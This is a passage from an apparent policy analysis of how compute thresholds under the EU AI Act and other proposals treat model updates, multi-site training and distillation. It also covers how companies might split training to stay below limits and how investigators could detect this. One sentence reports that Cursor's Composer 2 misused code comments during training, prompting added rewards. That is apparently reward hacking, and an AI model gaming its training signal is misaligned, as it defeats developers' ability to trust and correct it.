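If the three companies are independent, each compares its own update with the original model's training compute. Each update took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 25% of the base model's 6 × 10^24 and below the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^24. The guidelines don't explain whether "the original model" means A's base or the version that each company received, but the result is the same here, since C's update is 20% of the version it received and D's is about 17%. None of the three becomes a provider, A's total stays at 6 × 10^24,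 and nobody has to notify the Commission about the final model, even though training it took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

The result changes again if the companies can't be expected to know how much compute went into the base and can't estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a base with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for any other general-purpose model, including this one. Each update is 45 times that lower threshold, so B, C and D would all become providers. A company therefore has a good reason to find out how much compute its base used, or to estimate it from the number of parameters and training tokens, if it can, and to keep the calculation.

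A company that does become a provider has to document only its own modification and the new training data, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines. Its duties are heavier if the model also presents systemic risk.

A further gap arises when one independent company makes several updates. If B made all three, they would come to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 75% of the base. Each update alone is below the one-third threshold, but the running total passes it at the second. Section 3.2 refers to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular, and gives no instructions for adding successive modifications together. Adding them up fits the purpose of the test better, because the Commission wants to know whether the model has changed significantly, and a second update builds on the first. The one-third figure is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission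 could depart from it.

Independent companies routinely improve one another's open models, so this sequence does not mean that B, C and D evaded the rules. To show that A had arranged the sequence to stay below the threshold, an investigator would need evidence of dealings between the companies, such as contracts or payments, which machine logs do not contain.

### Composer and the one-third test

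When the Commission issued the guidelines in July 2025, it thought few modifications might yet reach one third of the original model's compute, and called the test "primarily forward-looking". Cursor released Composer 2 eight months later. By Robinson's figures, Cursor's training used three times the compute of the base model, which is nine times the test's threshold. For Composer 2.5, it used seventeen times the threshold. Cursor may count compute differently from the Commission, but the difference is unlikely to bring either model below the threshold.

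Cursor would therefore count as the provider of both models if it offers them in the EU. This applies even though customers can use Composer only inside Cursor's own software, because the guidelines treat a model as on the market when its provider builds it into a product sold in the EU.

Whether the models also exceed 10^25 FLOP depends on the base model's training compute, because the cumulative total includes the compute used to train inherited weights. Composer 2 would be over the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, so by the design formula it would reach that figure with about 13 trillion training tokens. About 8 trillion would be enough to put Composer 2.5 over. The guidelines' worked examples include much smaller models trained on 18 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, so both Composer models are probably over the threshold.

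The case also shows that an honest arrangement can easily look like concealment. Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, which users discovered from references to Kimi. Moonshot then said in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had not been open with its customers, but the missing credit wasn't evidence that it had taken the model without permission or built on another company's work to keep its compute figures down.

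### A cut-off at 15%

Counting every round of fine-tuning would be hard in practice because there are so many fine-tuned models. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most involved trivial amounts of compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

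The proposed cut-off was designed for the 2023 US executive order, which didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted. That order has since been revoked, so there is no longer a federal rule to amend, but the cut-off could still be useful to other legislators.

The figure comes from a calculation about the smallest improvement that anyone could reliably detect. It uses data from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how a language model's loss falls as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in that loss at about 1%. To be 95% confident of a real improvement, one needs a fall of about twice that, or 2%. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), the compute has to grow by a factor of

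0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which is an increase of 14.4%. They round this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The evidence is weaker than such a precise figure suggests. In the published Chinchilla formula, training cannot reduce the loss below a certain floor, and an exponent of about 0.15 describes only the part above that floor. Reducing the whole loss by 2% would therefore take considerably more than 14.4% extra compute. The calculation also concerns longer pre-training, while fine-tuning uses specially selected data and can achieve more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The 15% cut-off is better understood as an administratively convenient way to ignore thousands of small projects than as the point at which new abilities appear.

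It works quite well as a convenience. In the example with one base and three updates, the first update is already 25% of the base, so all the fine-tuning counts and the total still passes 10^25 at the third. If each update took only 10% of the base's compute, the first would not count, but the second would bring the sum to 20% and both would then count. A developer therefore gains nothing by splitting the fine-tuning into smaller rounds. At worst, a model could end up 15% above the limit without anyone counting the excess, which is half the error the Commission already tolerates.

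A legislator could adopt both the 15% and one-third figures, because the first determines whether fine-tuning counts toward a model's total compute and the second determines whether a new company becomes responsible for the model.

### An update or an instalment

Nearly every developer plans several training stages in advance, so a staged plan is no cause for suspicion. An investigator has to find out whether the developer planned a single stage, then split it up and called the later parts updates. The answer can determine whether the developer broke a limit that applies to each job or training run, while under a cumulative rule it mostly affects when the developer should have notified the regulator.

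The original compute budget is the best place to start when distinguishing evasion from ordinary updates. Developers reserve chips and money long before a large run begins, and Erben and colleagues propose that they notify the regulator when they commit those resources. A developer that reserved enough capacity for 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP but declared a run of 6 × 10^24 would need to explain the gap. One that budgeted for 6 × 10^24 and asked management for more money each time looks much more like a company making updates. Planning documents can show which happened, if they date from before the run.

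Evaluation between stages is weaker evidence, because developers also test their models during a continuous run. It becomes stronger if the results changed what the developer did next. For example, Cursor added rewards after it saw Composer 2 misusing code comments, a correction it could not have planned beforehand. If the developer fixed the settings and data for the second stage before anyone had tested the first, the evaluation does not explain why the training was split.

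It is harder to release a model between training stages just for appearances, because real customers use it and complain about it. But the lack of a release is little evidence of evasion, since developers routinely take a model from pre-training to reinforcement learning without showing it to anyone outside the company.

New data helps show that a later run is separate from the original if the data did not exist during the original run. Examples are user conversations with the previous version and tasks that the team wrote after that version failed. A change of data alone is weaker evidence, because developers often plan from the outset to move from general text to better and more specialised material.

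The training settings may also help show whether two models came from one run. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a stage, so that the model settles. If the adjustments were still large when the first "finished" model stopped, and the "update" continued with adjustments of the same size on the next portion of the same data, the two look like parts of one run. Some teams keep the adjustments large so that they can extend a run later if money allows, and an inspector should ask about that before concluding that the run was split to evade the rules.

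These signs are of little use for a model like Composer, which its developer updates several times a day. No single update has its own budget or release in any meaningful sense, and new data arrives continuously. For such a model, a regulator would do better to require the developer to keep a running total of compute and report when it passes a set amount than to ask whether each update was a separate project.

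## Training one model at several sites

Multi-site training spreads the training of a model over several places, much as restarts and updates spread it over time. Each site's operator sees only part of the work. The mathematics is the same as in the disaggregated structuring that Seferis and Fist describe.

### Exchanging updates less often

Most large training runs already divide their data between identical copies of the model, usually within one building. This is data-parallel training. Suppose M groups of chips each hold a full copy of the weights, θ. At every step, group m runs its own share of the batch through the model and calculates a gradient, g_m. The groups then exchange their gradients, average them and apply the same correction to every copy:

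θ_new = θ_old − η × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_M) / M

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The copies stay identical, as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But the groups have to exchange gradients at every step, and a slow connection holds all of them up.

Local SGD (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method) needs fewer exchanges. Each group first takes H steps alone, correcting its copy with its own gradient each time:

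θ_m ← θ_m − η × g_m

The copies drift apart because they learn from different data. After H steps, the groups average their weights, and all of them continue from the average:

θ_new = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_M) / M

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is a refinement that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It treats the distance each copy has moved during the round as if it were a gradient, and averages those distances:

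Δ = [(θ_old − θ_1) + … + (θ_old − θ_M)] / M

A second, "outer" optimiser then uses Δ to update θ_old. The simplest one sets θ_new = θ_old − Δ, which gives the average again. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds. This worked better in the tests.

DiLoCo is equivalent to data-parallel training when each group uses plain gradient descent and synchronizes after every step (H = 1). A tightly connected cluster and a set of distant sites can therefore run nearly the same procedure with different values of H.

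Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight groups that exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 that data-parallel training achieved with the same data and compute. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The models were very small by current standards, but later runs have used the same approach to train far larger ones.

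### How much data the sites exchange

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Suppose each site sends and receives that much at every exchange. A connection of 10 gigabits per second needs 112 seconds to carry 140 GB in one direction. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange after every step, the chips are idle more than 90% of the time. If the sites exchange every 100 steps, the chips compute for 1,000 seconds and are then idle for 112, about 10% of the time.

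Over 100,000 steps, each site would send out 14 million GB if the sites exchanged data at every step, or 140,000 GB if they did so every 100 steps.

Each exchange in DiLoCo still involves the whole model. A later version divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while the chips continue training. With 24 fragments, each exchanged once every 24 steps, a site training the 70-billion-parameter model would send about 6 GB at every step.

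### Three practices with similar mathematics

Linked data centres, pooled machines and federated learning can all use periodic averaging, but for different reasons.

| | Linked data centres | Pooled machines | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machines | One company | Many volunteers or firms | Whoever holds the data |
| Where the training data can go | Any of the company's sites | Any participant | It stays with its holder |
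| Usual connection | Private network, often dedicated fibre | Ordinary internet | Ordinary internet |
| Usual reason for the split | Not enough power or space at one site | No participant has enough chips | Privacy law or confidentiality |

Companies that link their own data centres often keep ordinary data-parallel training and pay for faster connections. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, cites two examples. Google split Gemini 2.5's training across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

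Even on one campus, it can be unclear what counts as a cluster. Meta trained its Muse models on Prometheus, a complex in Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as hundreds of thousands of chips in multiple connected buildings, working as a single machine. A rule that counted each building separately would split Prometheus into several clusters, although Meta publicly presents it as one.

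People with modest hardware can pool it to train a model that none of them could train alone. Prime Intellect, a company that organises such projects, trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 groups of eight H100 chips. Each group worked independently for about 38 minutes between synchronisations.

In federated learning, training takes place where the data is held. A group of hospitals might want a model that learns from all their scans, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection and American law restricts its disclosure. Each hospital can train a copy of the model on its own scans and send only the weight changes to a coordinator, which averages them. Banks can do the same with customer transactions, and phone makers with what people type. The records stay where they are, but weight changes can reveal something about them, so the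 method doesn't guarantee compliance with privacy law.

A site with unusual data can still take full part in a shared training run. Hospitals and banks, for example, hold different kinds of records, which could make averaging less effective. Douillard and colleagues tested this by sorting their training text by content, so that each group received different material. The final model was about as good as one trained on a random split.

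### Not enough power in one place

Power shortages are the best-supported reason for using several sites. Epoch AI's study notes projections that training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can supply. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would take some work. Connecting even 200 megawatts to the grid can take more than four and a half years.

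The study therefore modelled a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. About 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 100 days. It would use data-parallel training, so the sites would exchange gradients after every step, about once every five seconds.

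At two bytes per parameter, the gradients total 1.15 × 10^15 bits. The study assumes links of 6 × 10^15 bits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Sending the gradients over them would take about 190 milliseconds, and the distance would add another 24 milliseconds. Each exchange would take less than 5% as long as a training step, so the run would last at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings.

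This is a feasibility calculation, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would have that much power available. It also expects companies to prefer a single large campus for as long as they can find one. Finding one may already be getting harder. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join clusters in different regions.

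A power shortage is a much more convincing reason to split a training run among large sites than among small ones. The smallest site in Epoch AI's model would have about 110,000 chips and perform about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 150 times the EU's main threshold. A company that split a run this way would therefore still be far over the threshold at every site. The same explanation would be unconvincing for a run divided into clusters of a few dozen chips, because an ordinary commercial building could power a cluster of that size.

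### Failures, mixed chips and spare capacity

Training with groups of chips that don't wait for each other limits the damage from chip failures, much as Meta's recovery method does. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which a central program collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready. The program combines them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends the result to all the groups. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

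The team, from Google, simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the whole system. The chips spent 58% of their time on useful work with data-parallel training that could drop broken machines and continue, and 88% when they trained in eight independent groups. The team also trained a real 5-billion-parameter model while simulating these failures, and both methods gave almost the same scores on language tests.

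The chart in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), makes the gap look larger by comparing the 88% with 27%, the result for data-parallel training that can't drop broken machines. The 58% figure is the fairer comparison, because large developers already have software that can drop them.

Fault tolerance explains why a developer divides chips into groups, but not why the groups are far apart, because eight groups in one building would provide most of the same benefit. A developer who cites fault tolerance as the reason for using several cities should have another reason for the distance.

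One such reason is that a company's chips are already in different places. New chips don't reach every data centre at once, so a company may have newer chips in one region and older ones in another. In a test by Douillard, Rush and colleagues with two generations of Google's chips, the slowest groups of chips were 18% behind the fastest even before the team added other differences in speed. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Removing the wait raised this to 100%, and the model performed about as well.

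Another reason to train at several sites is to use spare capacity. The team began with four groups of machines and added up to 12 more at intervals, to imitate machines that are free at night. Total compute stayed the same, but training took 38% less time. Data-parallel training with the same extra machines cut training time by only 20%. Clusters that join and leave a run at odd hours may therefore be available only when other users don't need them.

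### A Google run and an open run

Google has also used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model across distant sites. Douillard reports that the model had 12 billion parameters and was trained on machines in four US regions, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, sending the whole model over such a connection takes 38 to 96 seconds. Doing that after every step would have made training very slow, and Google says its method was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

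This run was almost certainly far below the EU's main threshold. By the design formula, a 12-billion-parameter model would need about 139 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, far more than developers normally use for a model of that size. Google therefore had little reason to split the run to avoid that threshold, and it published the arrangement.

Covenant-72B is a larger example, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the company Covenant AI coordinated the training of a model with 72.7 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The design formula gives

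C ≈ 6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In every round, participants trained their copies of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. Participants made their updates more than 146 times smaller by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few possible values. They saved the rest to add to later updates.

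Because strangers could take part, a validator program checked their work. It tested whether an update reduced the model's errors, and whether it helped more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. This made it harder to earn rewards by copying someone else. The program accepted at most 20 updates per round and averaged 16.9. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run.

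Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%). Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was well behind the best models at its release. But it shows that scattered machines can jointly train a large and useful model.

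Covenant AI published the run's method and intermediate checkpoints, and a public blockchain listed the participants, but only by numbers that could change owners. The list could therefore show that 70 participants had contributed, but not who they were or where they kept their chips.

### What an outside observer sees

The operator of one site in such a run sees a cluster that stays busy for days or weeks and exchanges data with machines elsewhere. In Covenant-72B, the exchanges came about every 21 minutes. In the Google experiments with fragments, some data moved at every step. An observer who could watch several sites would see their clusters working during the same period and exchanging data with one another. The pattern would be much the same if the developer had split the work to evade a rule.

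A rule that measures each cluster separately will undercount the run in both cases. The compute behind the model is the sum over all sites,

C = C_1 + C_2 + … + C_M

but the rule compares each C_m with its limit. If 20 sites do equal work, each accounts for only a twentieth of the total, whatever the developer's motives were.

Each group in INTELLECT-1 had eight H100s, half the limit of 16 H100 equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the whole network had 112 at its peak, seven times the limit. Each participant in Covenant-72B had eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which put it just over the limit. If inspectors counted each location separately, they would flag every participant in Covenant-72B and none in INTELLECT-1, only because Covenant-72B used newer chips.

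Counting compute per participant gives a similar result. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants, so the average contribution was at most 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP. This is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would require approval for a training run, although the whole run used 48 times that threshold.

The EU's cumulative rule avoids this problem. Covenant-72B's total training compute is above the EU's 10^23 FLOP test for general-purpose models and far below 10^25. Under the Commission's guidelines, when several organisations develop a model together and place it on the market, the coordinator is usually responsible, but someone still has to find out which sites took part.

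Linked data centres are easier to track, since few companies can build them and the buildings are easy to spot. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who is training the most advanced models, but that a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. One reason is that machines generating attempts at tasks need only occasional copies of the weights. In INTELLECT-2, a later Prime Intellect project, these machines used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. An inspector who counted only the machines updating the model would have missed 80% of the total.

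Projects that pool computers over the internet are harder to track but much smaller. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest conventional runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade but warns that rules enforced only through large data centres would not reach them.

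### Signs of an open arrangement

According to modelling, training a model across several sites costs slightly more than training it at one site if the sites are linked by dedicated fibre, and considerably more if they use the ordinary internet. A developer who splits training should therefore be able to give a reason. The most convincing reason is a physical or legal constraint, especially one that also explains the size and location of the sites. For example, if power was short, there should be records of grid applications or a utility's refusal, and the sites should be about as large as the available power allows. A shortage doesn't explain the split if each site had power for twice as many chips but was built just below a regulatory limit.

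A claim that training was split between sites for privacy can also be checked against where the data is held. Hospitals that train on their own patients' records have a good reason to keep the work in separate places. That reason doesn't apply if all the sites hold copies of the same public text, or if the coordinator has already collected the records in one data centre. If the stated reason is spare capacity, clusters should have joined when other users didn't need them and left when they did.

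The arrangement is also more likely to be legitimate if the participants declared their common purpose before training began. A public announcement is easy to make, and a developer could leave out some of the sites. A declaration to the regulator that lists every site and the expected total compute is stronger evidence, because a dishonest developer would want to hide that total.

The list of sites should record each site's location, the number and type of its chips, and the dates it took part. The list needs updating when machines join or leave, which can happen at any time in a project like Covenant-72B. A blockchain can record that a contribution took place, but a regulator would also need to know who was responsible for the machines.

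An open arrangement has a named coordinator who can answer for the whole run. A company linking its own data centres is already the coordinator, while hospitals or volunteers have to appoint one. The coordinator should add up the compute from all the sites and keep records of the agreements between them. Individual participants often can't do this, because someone who contributes eight chips for a week may know nothing about the other contributors except that their updates arrived.

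## Building one model from another

Developers also build new models from old ones, either by starting from existing weights or by training a new model on an older one's outputs. In both cases, training the new model uses only part of the computation its abilities depend on. Laws and proposals differ on how much of the rest to count toward the new model's total.

### Why developers want smaller models

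The usual aim is a model that is cheaper to run. Each token a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs a tenth of the compute of one with 70 billion. Over 100 trillion tokens, the larger model would use

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^14 = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

and the smaller one 1.4 × 10^24. A popular service can save more compute by switching to a small model than it spent on training it. Small models also answer faster and fit on cheaper chips.

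Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mostly accuses other companies of misusing distillation, but it also calls the method legitimate and says leading laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. In ordinary training, it learns only from the token that came next. In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. If a sentence begins "She poured the" and continues with "tea", the teacher's probabilities also show that "coffee" would have been a good guess and "gravel" a bad one. The student therefore learns more from each token.

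The student's training minimises a loss with two parts:

L = (1 − α) × [−log q(y)] + α × T² × Σ p_T(i) × log[p_T(i) / q_T(i)]

Here y is the actual next token, q the student's probabilities and p the teacher's. The first part is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, summed over every possible token i, and is zero when they match. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. The temperature T flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens have more influence, and the factor T² keeps the second part from shrinking as T rises.

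For example, suppose T = 1 and there are three possible tokens. If the teacher's probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10% and the student's are 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085 with natural logarithms. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum.

In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training compute. In Alibaba's more recent Qwen3 technical report (2025), teaching an 8-billion-parameter model to reason by distillation took about 1,800 chip-hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning, and the distilled version scored higher. That tenfold saving applies to only one stage of training and excludes the compute used to train the teacher model.

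Running the teacher also takes compute, and it can take more than training the student unless the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, it performs about 20 operations per student parameter for each token, while training the student takes six.

### Learning from a teacher's text

A simpler method is to train the student on text generated by the teacher, much as if people had written it. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights or probabilities, so this also works when the teacher is available only through an ordinary online service. Developers often generate many answers to each question and keep only the best. They can also use the teacher to grade the student's attempts.

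Orca, a 2023 model with 13 billion parameters, learned in this way from explanations written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Orca may not have matched ChatGPT at everything, so this is a weaker measure of the saving than a comparison between equally good models.

### Reusing the weights themselves

A developer that starts from existing weights doesn't have to spend the compute that went into training them. By Cursor's own figures, this saved it about 25% of the total compute for Composer 2 and 15% for Composer 2.5, assuming it would otherwise have had to do the base training itself.

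A developer can also expand a small model by copying its weights into part of a larger one and then training the whole model. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies from 2022 to 2024 that found savings of 20% to 76%, depending on the method.

Pruning instead makes a smaller model from a larger one. The developer removes the layers or other parts that matter least, then trains the model further to recover lost performance, often using the original model as a teacher. In Nvidia's Minitron research (2024), making models of 8 billion and 4 billion parameters from one with 15 billion took up to 40 times fewer training tokens per small model than training from scratch. But the compute for all three models together fell by a factor of only 1.8, because that total includes training the largest.

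Merging combines the weights of two models of the same design:

θ_new = a × θ_A + (1 − a) × θ_B

where a is a number between 0 and 1. This takes two multiplications and one addition per parameter, half of what it takes to train on a single token. A team might merge a model that is good at coding with one that is good at mathematics, and so avoid training a third model on both subjects. The method usually works only if the two models share an ancestor, and the result can be worse than a model trained on both subjects together.

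### What the EU guidelines count

The European Commission treats reused weights very differently from reused outputs.

| Technique | Counts toward the new model | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from probabilities | The student's training | The teacher's training |
| Training on a teacher's text | The student's training, and the generation of private text | The teacher's training, and the generation of publicly accessible text |
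| Starting from existing weights | The training behind those weights, and all new training | |
| Merging | The training behind all the merged weights | |

Two similar small models can therefore have very different totals. Suppose one developer prunes a large model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and another trains a new model from random weights on the large model's outputs. The guidelines don't mention pruning, but their rule on existing weights would apparently add the full 4 × 10^25 FLOP to the first developer's total. The second developer's total would include none of that compute.

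When a developer trains on only part of a batch of synthetic data, the compute used to generate the discarded samples still counts, because the developer needed them to find the good ones. In the guidelines' example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. If the developer discards a whole batch as a failed experiment, the compute for that batch doesn't count, so the developer should record whether any of a batch went into training.

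The Commission excludes publicly accessible data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But this means that the same text from the same teacher adds to the student's compute total only if it stays private.

The guidelines are less clear about a teacher model that only supplies probabilities for text that people wrote. The rule on generating data doesn't obviously apply, because the teacher produces no synthetic text. But its probabilities clearly contribute to the student's capabilities, so counting the teacher's compute fits the guidelines' general rule better than leaving it out.

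A developer who buys a teacher's outputs should count the compute used to produce them, even though another company ran the teacher. It could estimate this as two operations per parameter per token, but the owners of closed models seldom publish parameter counts. The 30% margin helps little if the developer can only guess the teacher's size.

### When one company makes both models

Excluding the teacher's training is straightforward when different companies make the teacher and the student. When one company makes both, the exclusion conflicts with the lifecycle rule, which treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. On a broad reading, a small version distilled from a provider's own 4 × 10^25 FLOP model is still that model and carries all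 its systemic-risk duties. Yet the guidelines' own annex excludes the teacher's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model".

One way to reconcile the two passages is to ask whether the student had its own large pre-training run, since a model's lifecycle begins with that run. A student trained from random weights on trillions of tokens would then be a new model, and the provider would leave the teacher's training out of its total. A student made by pruning the teacher would be a continuation of the teacher, and its total would include the teacher's compute because it inherits the teacher's weights. The words about a parent that "coincides" with the model would only prevent double counting when a model learns from an earlier version of itself.

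The guidelines don't spell this out, and the reading leaves a difficult case unresolved. A provider might take an old small model and improve it mainly with the outputs of a new large one. It has done no large pre-training run for the small model, whose weights don't come from the large one. The safest course is to calculate the total both ways and, if the results fall on different sides of the threshold, ask the EU's AI Office.

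The exclusion matters most if the provider never releases the teacher. When a large teacher is on the market, its provider already has to assess its risks. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, keeps it in-house and sells only a student that falls below it. A company may also have an innocent reason to keep the teacher in-house, such as the expense of serving it. A regulator can't judge the arrangement without knowing that the teacher exists.

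### Other ways to count

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation, so the distillation clause may not have survived. The Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so no such clause is in force yet.

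Pistillo and Villalobos, writing before the EU guidelines came out, propose two ways to deal with reuse. Regulators could cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, regardless of the compute used for the student. They could also lower the threshold for models built through reuse by the same factor that reuse reduces compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that factor at up to ten, which would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP.

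The evidence for a tenfold saving in compute is mixed, and ten is better read as an upper limit than as a typical saving. Some of Pistillo and Villalobos's examples compare model sizes, while others compare compute or the number of training steps. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, while MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher. In reinforcement learning, agents that learned from existing agents matched them with roughly a tenth of the training, but surpassing them saved only a factor of two to five. The comparison between equally good language models found a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of the experiments weren't designed to measure savings.

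A stricter approach counts all of a new model's ancestors, meaning every model whose weights or outputs went into it, and the ancestors of those models in turn. This would treat reused weights and reused outputs alike. But the public web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so almost every new model would have almost every popular older model as an ancestor. A workable rule would need an exemption, such as one for data that provably existed before a certain date, and a way to avoid counting shared ancestors twice.

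### One student, four totals

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses the teacher to generate private training data with another 1 × 10^24 FLOP. (That much compute could generate about a trillion tokens from a teacher with 500 billion active parameters.) The company then trains a student model from random weights with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Method | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Limit of 10^25 |
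|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Under |
| EU guidelines, as a new model | 2 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Under |
| All ancestors | 4 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^24 + 1 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^25 | Over |
| Tenfold adjustment | 10 × 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | Over |

Multiplying the student's training compute by ten has the same effect as lowering its threshold to 10^24. The company does the same thing in all four rows, but it would be over the limit in two of them. An investigator who found the student just below a limit would therefore need to know which method the company had to use before asking whether it had done anything wrong.

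The adjusted total depends heavily on the chosen factor. This student passes 10^25 only if the factor is more than five. With the factor of 2.5 from the comparison between equally good models, its training would stay below that, at 5 × 10^24, or 7.5 × 10^24 if the synthetic data counted too.

Counting all ancestors has the opposite weakness, most clearly for very small students. A simple phone model trained with only 10^20 FLOP and help from the same teacher would also have a total above 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator would have to treat it like one of the largest models in the world. The tenfold adjustment would give it 10^21 FLOP. An adjustment based on measured savings is more sensible for a compute limit meant to find dangerous models, though someone would have to keep measuring the savings as methods change.

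### The accusations of 2026

Distillation became a political issue in 2026 for a different reason. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on the outputs of its model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies got around this by using resellers.

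Anthropic described several kinds of evidence. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched the company's published product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Many accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at a narrow set of abilities.

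Payment records and staff profiles help connect the accounts to a company. The repeated prompts suggest that someone was collecting training data, though a large test of Claude's abilities could also repeat prompts. A quick move to the newest model is weaker evidence, because a company that only wanted to compare its products with Claude would also switch quickly. The number of accounts is hard to interpret, since at least one reseller mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic published its conclusions and an approximate sample prompt, but not the logs outsiders would need to check those conclusions.

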